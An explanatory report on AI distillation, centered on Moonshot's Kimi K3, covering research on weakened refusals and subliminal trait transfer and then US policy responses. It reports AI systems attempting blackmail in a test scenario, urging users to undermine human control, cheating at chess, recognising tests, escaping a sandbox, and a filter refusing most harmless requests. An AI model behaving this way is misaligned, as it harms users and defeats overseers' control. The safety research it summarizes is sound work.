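Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused many harmful requests and trained each on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, partly to match the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. For comparison, they also fine-tuned copies on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher.

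The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, on the test where distillation did the most damage.

| Student | Test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Gemma and Qwen lost slightly more of their refusals in ordinary fine-tuning, without a teacher, than in distillation, so the teacher was not the main cause. Only Llama lost many more refusals in distillation. Formatting also mattered. Without the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, Gemma's compliance rose by only 3 percentage points instead of 35.

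Deliberately trying to copy a teacher's refusals can also make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the open-weight models Gemma, Qwen and Llama on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. Gemma's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after training, and Qwen's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama's small increase was within the range of chance.

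About a third of o1-mini's answers discussed sensitive subjects carefully instead of simply refusing. These may have taught the students to engage with dangerous requests without teaching them where to stop. Removing these answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found a related weakness in two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. For some prompts, whether the model refused could depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. The paper suggests that the distilled models may have learned to imitate the form of careful reasoning without learning to use it.

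Distillation is rarely the last stage of training, so a developer can later restore safeguards that it weakened. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distilling R1 had made the student models less safe. Further safety training then made them safer than they had been before distillation, with no notable loss in reasoning.

### Can traits pass through unrelated data?

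*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes how researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and train the student on the rest. The student then names cats unusually often when asked for its favourite animal.

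Weakened refusals can pass to a student in a similar way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered a Qwen model's internal calculations until it complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests. They then trained an unaltered copy of Qwen on the altered model's answers to harmless prompts. That copy complied with 60 of the harmful requests, compared with 6 for a copy trained on the normal model's answers. In the same experiment with Llama 2, the figures were 33 and 2.

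In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a student model picked up a tendency to cheat from its teacher. After training on number lists from the teacher, the student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of chess games, up from 10.9% before. It also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which an API customer usually cannot see.

In all of these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same pretrained base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This is probably because the same parameters affect many behaviours. Training a student that shares the teacher's base model to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other habits. In a model with different parameters, the same training can have quite different side effects.

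Moonshot pretrained Kimi separately from Claude, GPT and Gemini, so an American model's caution and hidden flaws are both unlikely to pass into Kimi through hidden patterns in unrelated data. But the condition does hold among Moonshot's own models, so an unwanted behavior in one of K3's nine specialist models could have spread to the finished K3.

Follow-up experiments suggest that a shared base model makes traits much more likely to transfer but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, an American open-weight model, in either direction. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect between model families after training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in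 only a few percent.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the same difference in much smaller models. The student's preference exceeded that of every control model in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and in 14% of runs when one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model. The typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points for identical models and 2.5 points for different ones.

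It is also unclear how often the effect appears in normal training. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less computing power because it trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect when training all parameters, but in a model with only 160 million of them.

### Could a cautious teacher make a safer student?

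A student model can learn some of its teacher's caution from ordinary written answers, even when the two models come from different families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They had both versions answer the same reasoning and knowledge questions, then trained students only on the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

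They then tested the students on scenarios that made them choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The cautious teacher's students also avoided harm more often than they had before distillation.

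This is good evidence for the counter-argument that a well-behaved teacher may make a student safer. If Claude handles risky decisions carefully, Kimi might learn some of that care from Claude's answers. But the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether students refused directly harmful requests, so a student could become more careful about harming people in a business decision without becoming better at refusing a request for malware. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, also had a weaker influence than the first.

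A developer that wants a safer student can also prompt the teacher for safer training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that all four models it tested were safer after training on reasoning written under safety instructions than after training on plain distilled reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training a small R1-distilled model on answers from Qwen3-8B improved the small model's safety by 25.3% but made its reasoning worse.

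The student model's developer can just as easily leave out the teacher's caution, because it chooses the prompts and can delete refusals before training. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If that is correct, DeepSeek wanted Claude's writing ability without its approach to politics.

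### What independent tests of Kimi found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has published two assessments of Kimi. In the first, a late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the model's skills and political censorship but did not report testing its safeguards against misuse.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or break into a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The assessment does not specify whether K3 lacked trained refusals for these tasks or a filter failed to catch them. It covered only cybersecurity, so it does not show how K3 handles requests in other areas, such as biological weapons.

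K3's limited hacking skill reduced the danger. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. K3 didn't gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in an average of 20. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, so these scores can't be used to compare how well each company's safeguards work.

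*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour. It compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the filter on, to a copy of the published weights on another company's servers, with no outer filter and with K3's reasoning switched off.

| Test | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
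| Attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

K3 itself therefore refuses most plainly unsafe requests, and much of the extra caution on Moonshot's service comes from the filter. The filter is also crude, since it blocked most of the harmless requests. It is hard to tell how much of the difference in the last two tests comes from the filter and how much from switching off the reasoning. The figures are rough because they come from one person's audit, whose appendix and main text give different refusal rates. Moonshot had not responded when Agarwal published the audit.

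The blackmail result may also understate how badly K3 would behave in ordinary use, because on Moonshot's service its reasoning usually mentioned that the scenario was a test. The reasoning named Anthropic in 53 of 100 traces. Anthropic had published the scenario, so K3 could have learned about it from the web rather than through distillation.

In August, K3 escaped from a test environment that UK AISI had developed. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw that gave K3 internet access, and reports no direct harm. Frontier Security, which disclosed the escape, warned that other models could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. The incident is therefore better evidence of a badly configured test than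 of a safeguard that K3 failed to inherit.

In early December, the list of CAISI's work on NIST's website included no assessment of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's current flagship. The K3 results may not apply to it, because K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3, which could have strengthened or weakened its refusals.

### Distillation or simpler causes?

None of these tests can show that distillation caused K3's weaknesses. Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training datasets, as NVIDIA's page for the model confirms. K3 may have attempted the cyberattacks because training on another model's outputs had weakened its refusals, or because Moonshot had never trained it to refuse security work. Many customers need that work for legitimate reasons, so Moonshot might have chosen to allow it.

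Other results also suggest that developers' choices affect how a distilled model behaves. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude, but Agarwal found that DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted blackmail in 98% of runs, far more often than K3 did in either setting. If both companies trained on Claude's answers, something else must explain much of the difference. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched 26% of the Communist Party talking points in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Moonshot's training choices or Chinese-language data are more likely explanations than imitation of an American model.

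Moonshot's decision to publish K3's weights more simply explains the lack of outside controls. UK AISI points out that people can remove safeguards from an open-weight model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors, and that the developer cannot recall copies. Downloaded copies of K3 also run without Moonshot's filter. These problems would exist even if Moonshot had trained K3 without another company's outputs, but distillation could make them worse by giving K3 skills it would otherwise lack.

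## What has the US government done about distillation, and is the complaint fair?

By early December 2026, the US government had accused Moonshot several times of distilling American models but had not sanctioned it for doing so. It had responded to distillation with advice, diplomacy and instructions to officials, and the bills that would go further were not yet law. The complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service is fair, but officials have a weaker case when they call the training itself theft, because American developers also trained on other people's work without asking.

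### The measures so far

Only one recent measure legally restricts Moonshot's business, and it concerns chips.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal effect on Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | House committee approves the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | None unless it becomes law |
| 23 April | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | None |
| 24 April | State Department message to US diplomats | None |
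| June | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | None |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot over Kimi K3 | None |
| 23 July | Bill on sharing information about threats | None unless it becomes law |
| 8 September | Advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | None |
| October | Bill on federal guidance against distillation | None unless it becomes law |
| 19 November | Overseas computing rule takes effect | Restricts suppliers of chips to Moonshot and all other Chinese companies |

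Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of government departments and agencies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a legal commentary that supports tougher action, quotes its main commitments. The government would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum created no penalty and, as Defense One (2026) noted, named no company.

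A day later, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. The timing was delicate because President Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, three weeks later. In NSPM-11, issued in June, Trump told the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026).

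The House bill, H.R. 8283, would go much further. It would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and decide whether to impose export restrictions or financial sanctions. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, this assessment would be due at the end of June 2027, so the bill could hardly affect Moonshot's work before then except as a threat.

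The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, but the defence bill was unfinished in mid-October. The full House had passed one version and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

The other two bills would mainly help companies defend themselves. One, announced the day after Kratsios's accusation, would let AI companies share more information about attacks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Companies were sharing little in April because they were unsure what competition law allowed. They have reason to be careful, since an agreement to block fraudulent accounts could turn into an agreement to refuse service to a cheaper competitor. The October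 bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### What a listing or sanctions would do

After Kimi K3 came out in July, officials and commentators discussed two possible punishments for Moonshot. The Commerce Department could put the company on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to send it almost any American product, software or technology that export law covers. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze Moonshot's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

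*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says neither had happened by mid-October. There were no reports of either by early December. The government already has both powers, so it could act without the new bill.

An Entity List designation would probably not stop distillation. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, citing its support for China's military, but Anthropic attributed 3.4 million Claude exchanges to Z.ai in June and July 2026. A listing restricts what suppliers can send to a company, but a distiller can still collect a model's answers through a reseller's account abroad. Moonshot also already needs a licence for the most advanced chips, so a listing would add fewer restrictions than it would for a company that could buy them freely.

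Financial sanctions would be more serious. American companies could not knowingly sell Moonshot access to models or computing power, or pay it for access to Kimi. Foreign banks and cloud companies might also stop serving Moonshot to protect their business in the United States.

### The September advisory

The government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. They said the companies used resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and set up software that switched to another route when an American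 company blocked one.

The agencies dated Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 or earlier. They wrote that the company had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2. Three agencies therefore support Kratsios's July claim about Fable. But their section on Moonshot gives no number of exchanges, no dates for the use of Fable and no basis for their claims. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

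Their list of models that Moonshot had distilled includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the list is right, Moonshot was already using Google's models at least two months before the November "switch" that Reuters reported. Moonshot may have moved to newer Gemini models in November or started to rely on them more. The list includes no Meta models, so it adds no support to the claim about Meta, which is the weaker half of the Reuters report.

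Some entries suggest that the agencies compiled the advisory carelessly. The advisory lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as separate models, although Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It also lists GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets people train on its outputs. Moonshot could have used that model without breaking any agreement.

The dates in the section on DeepSeek are a bigger problem. According to that section, DeepSeek used a group of American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of this, but a campaign that ended in mid-2025 could not have used a model released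 that September. The mistake is a good reason not to treat each entry on Moonshot's list as established, though it does not show that the accusation against Moonshot is wrong.

The advisory recommends, but does not require, that American companies look for suspicious patterns, share what they find and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altered responses could spoil a distiller's training data without alerting it, but they could also harm an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation. A hospital, for example, would notice a blocked request immediately, but might not notice that a program was slightly faulty until it was in use.

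### China's response

China's government defends distillation itself but has said little about how Chinese companies obtained the answers. On 9 September, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning dismissed the US advisory as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan (2026), *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The commerce ministry gave a longer reply the same day, which the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a normal way for models to learn from one another and accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The spokesperson also accused it of "double standards", saying that some American companies had disclosed that they distilled many Chinese models. China would take "resolute countermeasures",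 the spokesperson said, if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures, but said that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States.

In Xinhua's account, the ministry did not deny that the fraudulent accounts existed or that Chinese companies were connected with them. Chinese regulators took a related accusation seriously enough to investigate whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had exposed their customers' data to Anthropic.

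Chinese companies have said less than their government. Moonshot's best-known public reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who disputed only whether there had been time to distil Fable for K3. DeepSeek answered more directly about R1 in 2025, before the advisory. It wrote that it had not deliberately put text from OpenAI's models into its pretraining data, although the web pages it collected contained such text. That answer covers only pretraining in one period, not the later accusations about Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

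### Did American companies do the same to writers?

Critics of the complaint point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta built their models from books, articles and websites, mostly without asking the people who wrote them. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that who owns the data in AI systems is a difficult question.

Anthropic is an awkward accuser because it has also used others' work without permission. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies it had downloaded. The judge had ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

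In one respect, the authors had a stronger claim than Anthropic has against Moonshot, because they owned the copyright in their books, while nobody normally owns the copyright in text that Claude writes. A distiller that uses an API also pays for the answers, although at a price meant for ordinary customers.

The comparison helps Moonshot less on contracts. Most authors had no agreement with Anthropic, but anyone who opens a Claude or Gemini account agrees not to train a competing model on the answers. American law also limits what domestic companies can train on. In 2025 a federal judge decided that Ross Intelligence, an American company, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its legal summaries to build a rival search tool. Ross appealed. The case does not establish a right to Claude's answers, because people wrote the summaries.

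The charge of double standards has some force against American companies that call distillation "theft" while defending their own use of books, but it does not justify Moonshot's alleged conduct. If taking writers' work without permission was wrong, the same principle counts against opening accounts under false names.

### Is distillation ordinary reverse engineering?

Companies have long learned from competitors' products. A carmaker can buy a rival's car, take it apart and use what it learns to design a better one. In 1992 an American appeals court ruled that Accolade, a game company, could copy the code in Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The commerce ministry's description of distillation as "mutual learning" relies on the same idea.

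A company that trains on another model's answers learns something different. The carmaker learns how the engine works but still has to design and build its own. A distiller may learn nothing about how Claude works inside, but its student model learns to produce similar answers, and the more answers the distiller buys, the more of Claude's behaviour it can reproduce. In that sense, distillation is closer to recording a rival's best teacher for a million lessons and training a new teacher on the recordings.

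Contracts can also forbid reverse engineering that would otherwise be legal. Another American appeals court enforced such a ban in a software licence in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Gemini customers promise not to use its answers to build a competing model, whereas a carmaker that buys a rival's car usually makes no promise about taking it apart.

However, breaking that promise is not necessarily a national security threat. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the House bill in principle, thinks its definition of model extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies can rewrite their terms at any time, and Google's consumer terms, for example, cover even models that don't compete with any product. If Congress adopted companies' terms as its standard, companies like Google could help decide which foreign developers the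 government might sanction.

The word "freeriding" in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the economic complaint better than "theft". A free rider benefits from work that somebody else paid for. OpenAI may spend heavily on research before its model can solve a hard problem, and a distiller can then buy the solution for a few cents. One sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation. But free riding is common in technology and often legal. For instance, Moonshot published code for K3's new attention method, which American companies can study without paying for Moonshot's failed experiments.

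### American companies also use Chinese models

American companies use Chinese models in their products. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If Moonshot or Alibaba copied some skills from Claude or GPT, American businesses may be benefiting from distillation that their government condemns.

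But using these models does not make Cursor or Airbnb guilty of what Moonshot is accused of, because Moonshot and Alibaba chose to publish the weights and set the conditions for using them. DeepSeek's licence also allows American companies to distil R1, whereas Chinese companies do not have permission to distil Claude. The commerce ministry did not name the American companies it had in mind, so it is impossible to check whether any of them broke a Chinese developer's terms.

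The ministry's argument is stronger if it is about openness. Chinese developers let Americans use many of their best models, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. That restriction helps explain why a market for resold accounts exists, but Anthropic is entitled to choose where it does business, and Moonshot could have trained Kimi without Claude.

### False accounts, scale and national security

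The use of false accounts is the strongest part of the American complaint, because that objection holds even if distillation is a neutral technique that helps research and a model's answers are not property. If Moonshot secretly relayed its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, it deceived Anthropic about who was using the service and Kimi's customers about which model was answering them.

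The size of a campaign matters less to whether it is fair. If asking one question under a false name is wrong, asking 23 million is worse, but ordinary use of Claude does not become wrong because a customer asks many questions. A large number of questions mainly makes it more likely that the answers were useful for training and that a company organised their collection.

The three agencies argued that the size and sophistication of the campaigns showed that distillation was the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. That does not follow, because a company can put a lot of effort into collecting data that produces only a modest improvement. In the spring, Just Security acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer. The agencies' advisory contains no measurement of this, and K3's new design and much greater use of computing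 could account for a large part of its progress.

The national security argument is that skills from American models could reach China's military and intelligence services. Just Security describes a "distillation cascade", in which other Chinese developers learn from the first distiller's published models and the military can use the results. The risk is plausible, particularly for hacking. But the Chinese military can already download American open-weight models, and the advisory claims only that Beijing was "likely" aware of the distillation, not that Beijing directed it. Security is therefore a better reason to protect models with dangerous skills than to punish every use of a competitor's answers.

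### Would penalties slow Kimi more than chip controls?

Supporters of penalties present them as a way to make chip controls work. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that backs the House bill, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers get around the controls by copying American models instead of training their own. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, also recommends that the government address distillation and chip access together.

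This complaint has some merit, because a developer short of chips can still train on another model's answers. But distillation cannot fully replace pretraining, so chip controls can delay a new flagship model even if its developer has as many of those answers as it wants.

The available estimates are too close to show which restriction would hurt more. The DeepSeek researchers' estimate for losing distillation and a calculation that doubles the time between Kimi flagships both imply an extra lag of about three to six months. Neither figure is a measurement. The two effects may also overlap, because a developer with fewer chips would probably depend more on distillation.

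Chip controls are easier to enforce, though, because a data centre with thousands of Nvidia chips is large and expensive, and somebody has to supply it. A model's answers are text that a reseller can copy and sell many times. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that distillers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to stop than a direct attack. If a software company in another country sold its old Claude conversations to a data broker, the company would look like an ordinary customer to Anthropic.

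Sanctions would not erase those conversations, but they could deter Moonshot from using them, since it might decide that a small improvement to Kimi was not worth losing its American customers and suppliers. The threat works only if the government would withdraw it once Moonshot stopped. Just Security therefore favours leaving the decision to the president, because an automatic penalty would leave the government nothing to bargain with. But that discretion also lets a president drop the issue as part of a wider deal with China.

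So far, American companies' safeguards seem to have restricted distillation more than government action has. Reuters' source said safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and the agencies' recommendations were mostly steps for the companies to take.

### What penalties would cost users of Kimi

An Entity List designation would not affect most American users of Kimi, because it restricts exports to Moonshot, not downloads from it. A company could keep running K3 on its own computers, but it might need a licence to send non-public software or technical help to Moonshot. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers more carefully.

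Financial sanctions would cause more trouble, especially for companies that sell access to Kimi. Under the revenue-sharing terms of K3's licence, a host with $50 million in sales could owe Moonshot $15 million. Sanctions would make that payment illegal, but withholding it would break the licence, so the host would probably have to stop offering K3 unless the Treasury Department made an exception.

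The position of someone who had downloaded the weights for free is less clear. The emergency powers law does not let the president block the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. Moonshot's users could argue that published weights are information, but the government could reply that a model is a working product. Just Security expects American companies that have built products on Chinese models to face hard questions, and recommends giving them time to adjust.

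Those companies would then have to find a replacement. Switching from Moonshot's API to Claude Opus 5.5 would roughly double the price of each token. A business that needs to run the model on its own machines could not use Claude. It could use Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, although Kimi may still be better for some work.

The government has so far chosen less disruptive measures. Zhou describes technical safeguards, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight ones. A purchasing ban affects federal agencies that want to use Kimi, but it does not force start-ups to rebuild working products.
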